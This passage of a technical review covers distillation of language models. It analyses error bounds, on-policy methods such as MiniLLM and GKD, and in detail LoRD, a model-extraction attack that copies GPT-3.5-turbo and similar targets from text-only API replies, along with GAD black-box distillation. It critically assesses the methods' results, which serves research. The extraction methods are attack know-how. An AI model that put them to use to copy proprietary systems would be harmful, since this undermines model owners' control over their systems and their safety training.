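| 500 tokens | 0.5 | 107 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 368 |

Real replies fall in between. A clumsy word early on usually does no harm, and a model can sometimes correct an error in its working.

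### When length stops mattering

For years, researchers took the quadratic growth of error with reply length to be a basic limitation of learning from a fixed set of demonstrations. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that it depends on the training method. The classical analysis counts wrong steps one at a time, whereas cross-entropy, which the paper calls the logarithmic loss, fits the probability of the whole reply.

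The argument is simplest for a target that always gives the same reply to a prompt. The student's reply is identical to the target's up to the first token where they differ, so the first departure always comes after text of the kind the student trained on. The chance of a departure somewhere in the reply is therefore the same whether it is measured on the student's text or the target's, and training on the target's text reduces it directly. Replies with no departure match the target's exactly, so only the others can score worse.

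This leads to a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$J_T - J_S \;\le\; 8R\cdot\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J_T$ and $J_S$ are the average scores of the target and the student, $R$ is the highest score a reply can earn, $|\Pi|$ is the number of different students that training could produce, and $n$ is the number of stored replies. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the replies. With a million possible students, 1,000 stored replies and scores between 0 and 1, the student's average is at most 0.14 below the target's, with 95% confidence. Training a real network could produce far more than a million different students, so 0.14 isn't a prediction for real models.

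If the target's replies vary, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$. It still doesn't depend on length, as long as the score for a whole reply has a fixed range. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, letting the learner consult the expert while it practises can't improve on cross-entropy in general.

The important condition is that training must be able to produce a student identical to the target. Foster and colleagues designed most of their experiments to meet it by giving the student the same network architecture as the target. For a simulated walking figure and a player of the Atari game *Beamrider*, longer episodes didn't significantly widen the gap between student and target. The gap did grow with length in a simple language task, where the model had to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attribute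 this to longer sequences needing a more complex network.

### When length matters again

A copier's student usually can't represent the target exactly. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that the student's error can then grow with the length of the reply. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the student's and target's distributions over whole replies, which is 0 when the two are identical and at most 2. They construct cases in which the best available student is at a distance of ε², but cross-entropy training produces one at a distance proportional to ε²H, where H is the length of the reply, however many replies the copier collects. For example, if the best student is at a distance of 0.0001 and replies are 1,000 tokens long, the trained student may be at a distance of around 0.1,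 ignoring a constant factor.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Student 1 matches the target on 999 replies out of 1,000. The remaining reply is of a kind it can't handle, perhaps in a language it barely knows, and the student gives every token in that reply one-twentieth of the probability the target does. Student 2 handles all the replies fluently but gives the right final answer only 37% of the time, while the target is always right.

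Averaged over the target's replies, student 1's loss exceeds the lowest possible by 0.001 × H × log 20, or about 0.003 for each of the reply's H tokens. Student 2's loss exceeds it by log(1/0.37), or about 1, at any length. Minimising cross-entropy therefore selects student 1 at 100 tokens, where its excess is 0.3, but selects student 2 at 1,000 tokens, where student 1's excess is 3, even though student 2 is wrong nearly two thirds of the time.

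Rohatgi and colleagues prove a limit on the damage. If the target never gives a token more than W times the student's probability for it, cross-entropy picks a student whose distance from the target is at most roughly H log W times the smallest available, plus an error from having too few replies. That error disappears as the copier collects more. If no such W exists, no finite factor holds in general. If the copier also has the target's probability for each token of the stored replies, a modified loss removes the dependence on W, but the factor of H stays.

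Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that sums per-token losses must, in the worst case, have an error factor that grows with the reply length H. The proof covers some methods in which the learner consults the expert as it goes. But it assumes that the model uses different parameters at each position, which language models don't. The best student in the constructed case is also only $2^{-H}$ from the target, and for a reply of 100 tokens, even 100 times that distance would be undetectable. The result therefore limits what anyone can guarantee, but it is weak evidence about how real students behave. A method that compares candidate students on whole replies avoids the factor of H, but Rohatgi and colleagues consider it computationally impractical.

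If reinforcement learning does make a target harder to copy, longer replies are one plausible reason. A small student has more chances to make a mistake when it imitates a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before answering than when it imitates a chat model that answers in a sentence. This explanation differs from the mismatch of objectives that Liang and colleagues propose, and it would apply equally to a model that had learned to write long replies from supervised training alone.

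### Using the target to correct the student's own text

Imitation learning already had a remedy for compounding errors. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger, in which the learner attempts the task, the expert labels the situations that come up with the right action, and the learner trains again with these examples included. It outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and playing *Super Mario Bros.*

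The equivalent for language models is on-policy distillation. The student writes a reply, and the developer runs the target on that text to get its probabilities for the next token at each point. If the student writes that 85 minutes is 1 hour and 15 minutes, the target's probabilities at that point show that "15" was a poor choice and that "25" would have been better.

Gu and colleagues used this to minimise the reverse KL divergence. Each token in the student's reply earns a score of

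$$r_t = \log\frac{P_T(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{P_S(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

which is high when the target considers the token likely and falls as the student becomes too certain of it. Training raises the probability of tokens that lead to high total scores from that point on. This is reinforcement learning with the target in place of a reward model. If the target went through RLHF, its probabilities also carry some of the preferences of the original reward model.

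It also has the usual problem of reinforcement learning, which is that the student finds ways to score well without writing well. Gu and colleagues found that small students learned to repeat phrases, because a language model considers more repetition likely once it has started. They also learned to write very short replies or nothing at all. Gu and colleagues made three changes:

- At each position they drew the next token from a mixture of 20% target and 80% student, which kept the text sensible.
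- They divided the total score by the number of tokens remaining, so that short replies had no advantage.
- They calculated the effect of the immediate next token exactly over the whole vocabulary, which made training less noisy.

In a test with a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 student, the full method scored 27.4 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer. It scored 22.3 without the mixture, 17.4 without the length correction, and 27.0 without the exact calculation.

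Their largest comparison used LLaMA models, with 13 billion parameters for the target and 7 billion for the student. GPT-4 graded the replies, and the table gives the total grade as a percentage of the grade it gave to reference answers, on three sets of instructions:

| | Dolly | Self-Instruct | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on human answers, without distillation | 73.0 | 69.2 | 61.6 |
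| SeqKD | 73.6 | 71.5 | 62.6 |
| MiniLLM | 76.4 | 73.1 | 64.1 |
| Target | 79.0 | 75.5 | 65.1 |

SeqKD closed between 10% and 37% of the gap between the undistilled student and the target, and MiniLLM closed between 57% and 71%. On the smallest GPT-2 model, Gu and colleagues measured the extra error a student makes when it continues its own text. This error kept growing with the length of the reply for the methods that trained on fixed text, while for MiniLLM it was much lower and stopped growing after about 150 tokens. This is direct evidence that errors compound in practice, although the models were very small.

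MiniLLM changes the divergence and the training text at the same time, so these results can't show which change helped. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, separated the two. Their method, generalised knowledge distillation (GKD), minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{stored text}}\left[D(P_T\|P_S)\right] \;+\; \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{student's text}}\left[D(P_T\|P_S)\right]$$

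where D can be any measure of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, averaged over the positions in a reply, and λ is the share of training text that the student writes. Setting λ to 0 with the forward KL divergence gives ordinary distillation. GKD treats the student's text as given and adjusts only the predictions made on it, which Agarwal and colleagues argue makes it simpler and more stable than MiniLLM. The student still needs some supervised training first, so that its text is good enough to learn from.

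"On-Policy Distillation of Language Models" tested generalized knowledge distillation (GKD), which can train a student on text it writes itself. It distilled a T5 model of about 3 billion parameters into students of 77 million to 800 million. Averaged over the student sizes, GKD improved the starting student 2.1 times as much as standard methods did on summarisation, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. Training only on the student's own text generally worked best. In one test, GKD with 5% of the summarisation data and no human-written summaries beat ordinary distillation with the full dataset.

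The best divergence depended on the task, however. Forward KL worked well for arithmetic, reverse KL was much better for following general instructions, and measures in between did best for translation. For summarisation, the choice hardly mattered when the student always picked its most probable token. The evidence for training on the student's own text is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular divergence.

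The targets in both papers had learned from supervised examples, without reinforcement learning, yet SeqKD still performed worse than on-policy distillation. So when an on-policy method beats cross-entropy on a target trained with RLHF, that result alone can't show that RLHF was the reason.

These gains also come from models that are now very old. Agarwal and colleagues' target solved 27.9% of its grade-school mathematics problems, against 93% for Olmo 3 Think on similar problems. A current model could improve by a quite different amount. But the approach has become a busy area of research. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists papers from as recently as October 2026, with applications including reasoning over long documents and models that handle images.

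### Why these methods need more than text

MiniLLM and GKD both need the target's probabilities for tokens that the student chose, which a copier with text-only access can't see. The copier can send the same prompt to the target, but it gets back the target's own reply, which doesn't evaluate the student's reply.

Repeated queries show how often the target gives its common replies, but not how probable one particular long reply is. If the target would give each of 200 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 7 in 10 billion, so the copier would almost certainly never see it in the samples. The samples would look the same whether the target rated the reply as excellent or terrible.

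An API that returns logprobs doesn't fully solve the problem either. Liang and colleagues used logprobs from GPT-3.5-turbo, but these described the target's replies, not the student's. MiniLLM's mixture also needs the target's probabilities while the student is writing. Gu and colleagues designed MiniLLM for developers who have this access and treat copying through an API as a separate problem. A copier with only the target's text can still train a student on the student's own answers, but needs another way to judge which of them are good.

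### Copying ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

In early 2023, several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's replies by cross-entropy and reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using students of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters, built on GPT-2 and LLaMA, and between 300,000 and 150 million tokens of data. The data came from published conversations, including about 50,000 from the website ShareGPT, 27,000 replies from a research dataset and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on Discord.

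About 70 crowd workers compared the students' replies with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But training on the copied answers did not improve the students' results on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, and sometimes made them worse. Adding more copied answers didn't help, but starting from a larger model did.

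Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference to what the students had learned. The students wrote confident, well-organised replies like ChatGPT's, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge missed the errors in them. When asked how one reinforcement-learning algorithm improves on another, both ChatGPT and the best student gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the student's was completely wrong.

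Cross-entropy is unlikely to be the main reason the students failed, even though OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF. In a second experiment, Gudibande and colleagues generated 6,000 questions similar to those in Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained students on ChatGPT's answers. The students improved greatly on the test and quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy. The target and the loss were the same as before, but the training data matched the test more closely. A student can't learn a fact from replies that never mention it, whatever divergence it minimises. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that matching ChatGPT across all tasks would take far more data or a better starting model.

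Later results fit this explanation. The small query budgets that worked for Liang and colleagues were for narrow tasks. Olmo 3 Think's supervised stage used more than 25 times as many examples as Gudibande and colleagues' broad dataset, and all of Think's examples were reasoning traces. Think then solved far more grade-school mathematics problems than the RL-Zero models, which skipped that stage. Think also received preference training, which RL-Zero didn't, and this may explain part of the difference. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain if cross-entropy transfers only style. Cross-entropy seems to transfer ability too when the copied text contains the working as well as the answer, and when there is enough of it on the skill in question.

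## Locality Reinforced Distillation step by step

Locality Reinforced Distillation (LoRD) also trains the student on its own answers, but it ranks them without the target's probabilities, so text-only access to the target is enough. The student writes two answers to a prompt, and the preferred answer is the one whose probability rose more as training moved the student towards the target's replies. Liang, Ye and colleagues first described the method in *Alignment-Aware Model Extraction Attacks on Large Language Models* (2024), an early version of their LoRD paper.

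### One training period

The copier sends each prompt to the target once and stores the reply. Training then runs for 512 rounds, which Liang and colleagues call periods, without any further queries. In every period the student writes two new answers to each prompt, for use in the next period. The training program then goes through the prompts and does the following for each:

1. It takes the two answers that the student wrote to this prompt in the previous period.
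2. It measures how much the student's probability for each answer has changed since that period ended.
3. It labels the answer with the larger rise, or the smaller fall, as preferred ($y^+$) and the other as rejected ($y^-$).
4. It checks the preferred answer against two thresholds. If the answer fails, the target's stored reply takes its place, which Liang and colleagues call a cold start.
5. It computes the loss and adjusts the student's parameters.

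Write $P_{t-1}$ for the student at the end of the previous period and $P_t$ for the student now. The change for an answer y to prompt x is

$$\Delta(y) = \log P_t(y|x) - \log P_{t-1}(y|x)$$

Suppose the prompt is a German sentence about a train and the target replies "The train arrives at 11:05." The student gives two answers, "The train will arrive at 11:05" and "The train comes at 11:05 o'clock on." Training that makes the target's reply more probable will probably also make the first answer more probable, because it has similar wording and the same parameters produce both. The clumsy second answer should gain less probability, or lose some. Liang and colleagues describe an answer that becomes more probable in this way as being in the neighbourhood of the target's reply, hence the "locality" in the method's name.

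This signal is indirect because the ranking doesn't compare either answer with the target's reply. When the program reaches a prompt, the student has changed only through training on earlier prompts in that period, and part of that training made answers the student itself had written more likely. For the first prompt of a period, the student hasn't changed yet, so both changes are zero and the program ranks the pair arbitrarily.

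### The loss

LoRD uses the log-ratio of the preferred and rejected answers' probabilities in place of a reward model's score. Liang and colleagues begin with a version that also weights each prompt by how far the student and the target disagree about the target's reply, $y_T$:

$$-\sum_x \left|\log\frac{P_T(y_T|x)}{P_t(y_T|x)}\right| \cdot \log\frac{P_t(y^+|x)}{P_t(y^-|x)}$$

The weight counts as a fixed number during training, so the student can't lower the loss by changing it. It would make the student learn most from prompts where its probability for the target's reply is furthest from the target's own. But text-only access doesn't reveal $P_T$, so Liang and colleagues set it to 1, and they drop the student's probability from the weight as well to keep training stable. This leaves the objective term:

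$$\mathcal{L}_{obj} = -\sum_x \log\frac{P_t(y^+|x)}{P_t(y^-|x)}$$

Every prompt now counts equally, and the target's reply no longer appears in this term unless a cold start puts it there.

The target's reply comes back in the regularisation term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{reg} = -\sum_x \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{P_t(y_T|x)}{P_t(y^-|x)}\right)$$

The clip function replaces any number above a fixed range with the range's upper limit, and any number below it with the lower limit. In RLHF, the corresponding term penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point. Liang and colleagues avoid that penalty because it requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Their replacement pulls the student towards the target's reply and away from the rejected answer, but doesn't keep it near its starting point.

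The full loss adds the two terms and passes the sum through a sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\;\sigma\left(\log\frac{P_t(y^-|x)}{P_t(y^+|x)} + \text{clip}\left(\log\frac{P_t(y^-|x)}{P_t(y_T|x)}\right)\right)$$

Both ratios are now inverted, so the minus signs are no longer needed. The loss falls when the student makes the preferred answer and the target's reply more probable and the rejected answer less probable. Liang and colleagues also give a version in which λ<sub>1</sub> divides the weight between the two terms, which are weighted equally by default.

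### One step in numbers

Suppose the student has written two answers of 50 tokens each, A and B. Since the end of the previous period, the log-probability of A has risen by 1.5, from −42 to −40.5, and that of B has fallen by 1, from −40 to −41. LoRD ranks answers by the change in their log-probability, so A becomes the preferred answer and B the rejected one, even though B was about 7.4 times as likely as A at the end of the previous period.

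The objective term contributes −41 − (−40.5) = −0.5. For the regularisation term, suppose the student currently gives the target's reply a log-probability of −42.5. The ratio is then −41 − (−42.5) = 1.5. Liang and colleagues don't state the range of the clip, so we assume it is −2 to 2, which leaves 1.5 unchanged. The sum is 1.0 and the loss is σ(1.0) = 0.73.

The slope of the sigmoid at that point, 0.73 × (1 − 0.73) or about 0.20, determines how strongly this step moves each answer. The step raises the log-probabilities of A and of the target's reply with a strength of 0.20 each. B appears in both ratios, so the step lowers its log-probability with a strength of 0.39.

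The table repeats the calculation for a target's reply that the student finds much more likely than B, and for one that it finds much less likely:

| Student's log-probability for the target's reply | Ratio before clip | Ratio after clip | Loss | Push up on A | Push up on target's reply | Push down on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −11 | −2 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| −42.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
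| −55 | 14 | 2 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

When the ratio is outside the range, a small change in the probability of the target's reply doesn't change the clipped value. The push on that reply is therefore zero, and the regularisation term only weakens or strengthens the push on A and B. This is reasonable in the top row, where the student already gives the target's reply far more probability than B. In the bottom row, the student has the most to learn from the target's reply, but the step only trains it to prefer one of its own answers to the other. The target's reply can affect training again if raising A's probability also raises the reply's, or if B's probability falls far enough to bring the ratio back within range.

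Removing the clip would make the bottom row worse, because the sum inside the sigmoid would be 13.5, where the curve is almost flat, and every push would shrink to about one millionth. So with this loss, the clip allows some learning on difficult prompts, but that learning doesn't come directly from the target.

### When the target's reply takes over

The target's reply can also enter the loss through the cold start. Liang and colleagues use two thresholds, 0.8 for the student's probability of the preferred answer and −0.1 for the change in its log-probability, but they give two different rules for applying them. In their written description, the student's answer stays only if it passes both thresholds, while in their printed algorithm, the target's reply replaces it only if it fails both.

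In the example, the written rule replaces answer A with the target's reply, but the printed algorithm keeps A. A has risen by 1.5, so it passes the threshold for change, but its probability is about 3 in a billion billion, so it fails the threshold for probability. It still fails if the probability is averaged over the tokens, because A's typical probability per token is 0.44.

Anyone reimplementing LoRD from the paper has to choose between the written rule and the printed algorithm, and the choice could change the results. A sentence-length answer rarely has a total probability of 0.8, so the written rule would replace nearly every preferred answer, and LoRD would mostly train the student to prefer the target's replies to its own. The printed algorithm replaces the preferred answer only when both of the student's answers have become less probable, so training would depend mostly on the student's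 own ranking.

There is another problem if the probabilities refer to whole answers, as the notation implies. After a cold start in the bottom row of the table, the target's reply appears in both terms, and the sum is 14 + 2 = 16. The sigmoid is also flat at 16, so the student would learn almost nothing from the reply meant to correct it. Direct preference optimisation avoids this by taking the logarithm of the sigmoid, which keeps the gradient large when the student is badly wrong.

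Averaging per token avoids this problem. The same cold start would give a sum of 0.56, which is well away from the flat part of the curve, and the clip wouldn't apply. A threshold of 0.8 also makes more sense for an average than for a whole sentence, so the experiments may have used averages. The distinction hardly matters for multiple-choice answers because they are short.

### What the experiments compared

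In the main experiments, the target was GPT-3.5-turbo and the student was Llama3-8B. Liang and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version of the student, which Meta had trained partly with preference data. It could therefore write reasonable answers before it was trained on any from the target.

For each task, the experiments trained a separate student on the target's replies to 16 or 64 prompts from a public dataset and tested it on other examples from the same dataset. Each reported result is the average of five training runs, with a standard deviation. The paper's reason for the small budgets is that students learned these tasks from a few examples and improved only slightly after that.

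LoRD saves queries by using more computation. With 64 prompts, 512 periods and two answers per prompt in each period, the student generates about 65,000 answers to learn from 64 of the target's. Cross-entropy training uses the same 64 target answers without requiring the student to generate any.

### Translation

The translation students learned from 16 sentences per language. The table gives BLEU-4 scores, which are based on matching runs of up to four words, on a scale from 0 to 1. Standard deviations are in brackets.

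| Into English from | Target | Student before copying | Cross-entropy | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.377 | 0.130 | 0.302 (0.01) | 0.308 (0.00) |
| Czech | 0.313 | 0.105 | 0.245 (0.01) | 0.249 (0.00) |
| Finnish | 0.252 | 0.085 | 0.173 (0.02) | 0.196 (0.00) |

LoRD had higher BLEU-4 scores than cross-entropy distillation on all three languages. On German and Czech, its lead was smaller than the normal variation between cross-entropy runs. On Finnish, it closed about 66% of the gap between the untrained student and the target, while cross-entropy closed 53%. Finnish is the only language where LoRD's BLEU-4 advantage seems real, but both Finnish students had the same BERTScore, 0.905.

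Both methods more than doubled the German score after training on only 16 sentences. A model can't learn German from 16 sentences, so the student must have already known most of what it needed. It probably learned the expected form of the answer.

The results on WikiSQL, where a model turns a question into a database query, support this. Before distillation, the student's replies contained 66% of the reference query's text, slightly more than the target's 62%. But only 23% of the student's text matched the reference, compared with 59% for the target, which suggests that the student surrounded its queries with explanations. After cross-entropy training on 64 replies, both of the student's figures were 56%. The student had mainly learned to leave out the extra text, and 64 examples are enough for that.

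### Question answering

PIQA tests physical common sense by asking which of two ways of doing something would work. After 64 queries, the students' accuracy was:

| | PIQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.828 | 0.414 |
| Student before copying | 0.622 | 0.391 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.760 (0.02) | 0.381 (0.17) |
| Distillation from token probabilities | 0.759 (0.02) | 0.463 (0.03) |
| LoRD | 0.785 (0.01) | 0.408 (0.05) |

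LoRD's lead of 0.025 on PIQA is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real, though modest. Distillation from the target's token probabilities did no better than cross-entropy, although it used more information about the target. The limit of five candidates per position probably isn't the reason, because a choice between two options shouldn't need more.

The results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, are weak evidence about any method. The standard deviation for cross-entropy is 0.17, more than twice the gap between the best and worst averages in the column. The target also scored below 0.5, the expected score from guessing between two options.

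One possible cause is that the correct option was always in the same position. Every model in the comparison has a precision of exactly 0.5 and a recall of half its accuracy, which is what averaging over the two answer positions would give in that case. A model could then score well just by tending to choose that position. This would allow a copy to beat the target, as the one distilled from token probabilities did, without being more truthful.

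### Writing, summarising and safety

Liang and colleagues trained students on seven other datasets, with 64 queries each. Two involve database queries (WikiSQL and Spider), two turn facts or keywords into sentences (E2E NLG and CommonGen), and three are for summarising. The table gives Rouge-L scores out of 100:

| | Target | Student before copying | Cross-entropy | LoRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSQL | 59.7 | 33.2 | 55.8 (1.2) | 56.7 (2.1) |
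| Spider | 21.8 | 12.7 | 14.3 (1.6) | 18.8 (0.1) |
| E2E NLG | 51.4 | 35.9 | 50.4 (0.9) | 50.2 (0.9) |
| CommonGen | 36.1 | 21.6 | 35.1 (1.6) | 34.6 (0.9) |
| TLDR (Reddit posts) | 18.4 | 16.4 | 18.9 (0.4) | 18.0 (0.2) |
| CNN/Daily Mail (news) | 28.2 | 18.8 | 19.3 (0.1) | 19.1 (0.1) |
| SamSum (chats) | 31.6 | 25.5 | 31.0 (1.7) | 30.2 (0.6) |

Cross-entropy scored higher on five of the seven, although most of the differences are within the variation between runs. LoRD had a clear lead only on Spider, where even the target scored poorly. The order changes with other measures. By BERTScore, for instance, LoRD was ahead on TLDR and SamSum. On news articles, neither method changed the student's scores much.

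Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the two methods are statistically indistinguishable on summarisation, and suggest that the task is easy enough for cross-entropy to match the target. This explanation fits the results on TLDR and SamSum, but not those on the news articles, where both students stayed about nine points behind the target. They also write that LoRD "significantly outperforms" cross-entropy across their tables, and Liang repeats the claim in his web summary. The tables support a weaker conclusion, that LoRD did clearly better on Spider and probably better on PIQA and Finnish, and that the methods were otherwise close.

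The safety results are a more direct test of the argument behind LoRD. If the method suits targets trained with RLHF, it should be good at copying the behaviour that RLHF is meant to produce, such as avoiding offensive replies. Liang and colleagues tested this with SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training. LoRD did worse on two measures, profanity and severe toxicity, so it had no consistent advantage.

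### The claim of 87% fewer queries

Liang and colleagues measured how many queries each method needs by starting with four PIQA prompts and adding more until the student's accuracy stopped improving. LoRD generally scored higher than cross-entropy distillation for the same number of queries, and its accuracy levelled off with about 87% fewer queries.

The figure comes from one dataset and depends on judging where a noisy curve becomes flat. When repeated runs with the same budget differ by a couple of percentage points, improvement could easily appear to stop at a different budget. The figure also doesn't test Liang and colleagues' argument about the number of possible replies, because PIQA has two possible answers and leaves almost nothing to explore. Something else must have helped LoRD there, perhaps that training on its own changing answers makes the student less likely to memorise the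 few answers it has.

The practical value is also limited, because a few hundred multiple-choice questions cost very little to send, and LoRD replaces them with thousands of answers that the student has to generate. The saving would matter more to a copier whose queries are long or who has a reason to send few, but Liang and colleagues didn't measure it on such tasks.

### Removing parts of the method

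Liang and colleagues tested which parts of the loss matter by changing one at a time and repeating the German translation experiment:

| | BLEU-4 | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| Full LoRD | 0.271 | 56.1 |
| Without the sigmoid | 0.238 | 50.4 |
| Comparing the target's reply with the preferred answer instead of the rejected one | 0.259 | 54.1 |
| Without the regularisation term | did not converge | did not converge |

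Without the regularisation term, the target's reply can enter the loss only through a cold start. The student then learns mostly from its ranking of its own answers, and that ranking depends on what it learned in earlier steps, so nothing corrects an early mistake. The failure shows that LoRD depends heavily on the target's replies. The ablation doesn't include a version that keeps the target's reply but removes the preference between the student's two answers, so it doesn't measure how much that preference, LoRD's main innovation, adds.

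Liang and colleagues conclude that the sigmoid isn't essential, because training still works without it. But removing it lowered BLEU-4 by 0.033, more than five times LoRD's lead over cross-entropy on German in the main results.

A bigger concern is that the full method scored 0.271 here, although Liang and colleagues say they used the same settings as in the main experiment, where LoRD scored 0.308. The new score is also lower than the 0.302 that cross-entropy scored in the main experiment. The ablation has no cross-entropy row and no standard deviations, so we can't tell whether cross-entropy would have dropped too. If the same method with the same settings can vary by 0.037, LoRD's lead of 0.006 in the main experiment is very weak evidence that it is better than cross-entropy.

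### Small students and other targets

LoRD needs a student that can already write some good answers. In Liang and colleagues' translation tests with students of different sizes from Meta's OPT family, LoRD sometimes did worse than cross-entropy when the student had fewer than a billion parameters. They attribute this to the difficulty of starting exploration with a very small model. A student that small will often write two bad answers, and preferring one of them teaches it little. Cross-entropy doesn't have this problem, because it always trains on the target's reply. From these tests, Liang and colleagues estimate that 2.7 billion parameters are enough to copy a narrow skill.

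They also tried three targets, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with five students of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Copies of GPT-4 matched their target slightly less well than copies of the other two. The choice of student mattered more. Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, did about as well as Llama3 with 8 billion, while the older OPT model with 6.7 billion did noticeably worse.

Liang and colleagues measure this match, which they call fidelity, by dividing the student's score on a task by the target's. On German translation, LoRD's student scored 0.308 and the target 0.377, a fidelity of 82%. A student could score 100% with answers very different from the target's, so the measure shows relative capability more than fidelity in the usual sense. Students improved a great deal on database queries, turning data into text and translation. By this measure, they came close to the target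 on the first two but stayed well behind on translation.

All three targets are chat models from 2024 or earlier, and none of them writes a long reasoning trace before answering. LoRD's results therefore provide little evidence about copying current reasoning models, whose replies can run to thousands of tokens. With longer replies, the student would need more computation to generate each of its own answers, and the change in an answer's total probability would be harder to interpret because it would combine thousands of separate choices.

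"Extraction" also has a narrow meaning in these experiments. Each student learned one task from at most 64 prompts and was tested on examples from the same dataset, so none is a general substitute for GPT-3.5-turbo. A general substitute would need to improve across many tasks at once. In Liu and colleagues' broader benchmark, LoRD's average accuracy was 57.4%, against 61.1% for cross-entropy.

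## Other ways to train a student on its own answers

LoRD's main weakness is its reward signal, which reflects the target's reply only indirectly. Other methods also train the student on text it wrote, but judge that text differently:

| Source of the reward | Example | What the copier needs from the target | Main problem found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second model that learns to recognise the target's replies | Generative adversarial distillation (GAD) | One reply per prompt | Expensive training that is hard to balance |
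| The assumption that the target's reply is better than the student's | SODA | One reply per prompt | The assumption weakens as the student improves |
| The target's opinion of the student's answers | The target as judge | A new judgement for each answer or pair | Many queries and biased choices |
| An estimate of the reward behind the target's RLHF | Inverse reinforcement learning | Replies from the target before and after RLHF | The earlier version is rarely available |

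### A second model as judge

In GAD, which Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a network called the discriminator scores replies. It reads a prompt x and a reply y and returns a number D(x, y). It starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer for the score, and it learns by minimising

$$-\log\sigma\left(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\right)$$

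where $y_T$ is the target's stored reply, $y_S$ is a reply the student has just written, and σ is the sigmoid function. If the target's reply scores 2.0 and the student's 0.5, the discriminator gives a probability of 0.82 that the first one is the target's, and the loss is 0.20. If it can't tell them apart, the scores are equal and the loss is 0.69.

The student is trained to raise the score of its own replies, which works against the discriminator. Together they play a minimax game, in which one side maximises the quantity that the other minimises:

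$$\max_{\text{student}}\;\min_{D}\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\log\sigma\left(D(x,y_T)-D(x,y_S)\right)\right]$$

The student trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The student writes eight replies to a prompt, and the algorithm turns each reply's score into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, in a smaller group of four replies that score 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and −0.4, the average is 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

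The drawback of this conversion is that four replies scoring 1.010, 1.004, 1.002 and 0.996 get the same advantages, although the discriminator barely distinguishes them. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) identifies converting scores to advantages as the main difficulty when a discriminator replaces the target's own feedback.

Before this stage, the student trains by cross-entropy on the target's replies for one pass through the data, while the discriminator trains on the same prompts. The copier sends each prompt to the target only once and reuses the reply throughout.

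### What the discriminator can learn

GAD has a close connection to MiniLLM, which needs the target's probabilities. Suppose the discriminator sees two replies, a and b, one from the target and one from the student. The odds that a is the target's are $P_T(a)P_S(b)$ to $P_T(b)P_S(a)$. The loss is lowest when the difference between the two scores equals the logarithm of these odds, so the ideal score is

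$$D(x,y) = \log\frac{P_T(y|x)}{P_S(y|x)} + c(x)$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average. The rest is MiniLLM's score for a whole reply, and its average over the student's replies is the negative reverse KL divergence. In the ideal case, then, GAD minimises the reverse KL divergence using only text.

In the earlier example of a limited student, student A gives a bad answer 34% of the time, and the target gives it 4% of the time. Cross-entropy barely penalised that answer. An ideal discriminator would score it at −2.14 and each good answer at 0.37, so training would quickly make the bad answer less frequent.

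A real discriminator falls short of this because it has only one target reply per prompt and must generalise from other prompts. It can probably learn how the target lays out an answer more easily than whether a particular answer is right. It also starts with the student's knowledge, so it may miss errors that the student would also miss.

### GAD's results

Chi and colleagues collected replies from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to about 200,000 prompts taken from LMSYS-Chat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. They trained five students of 3 to 14 billion parameters. For each test prompt, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer and then graded the student's reply against it. A score of 50 means the two were equally good. The table gives the scores on new LMSYS-Chat prompts and the average over three other instruction sets, Dolly, Self-Instruct and Vicuna:

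| | LMSYS: before | SeqKD | GAD | Other sets: before | SeqKD | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
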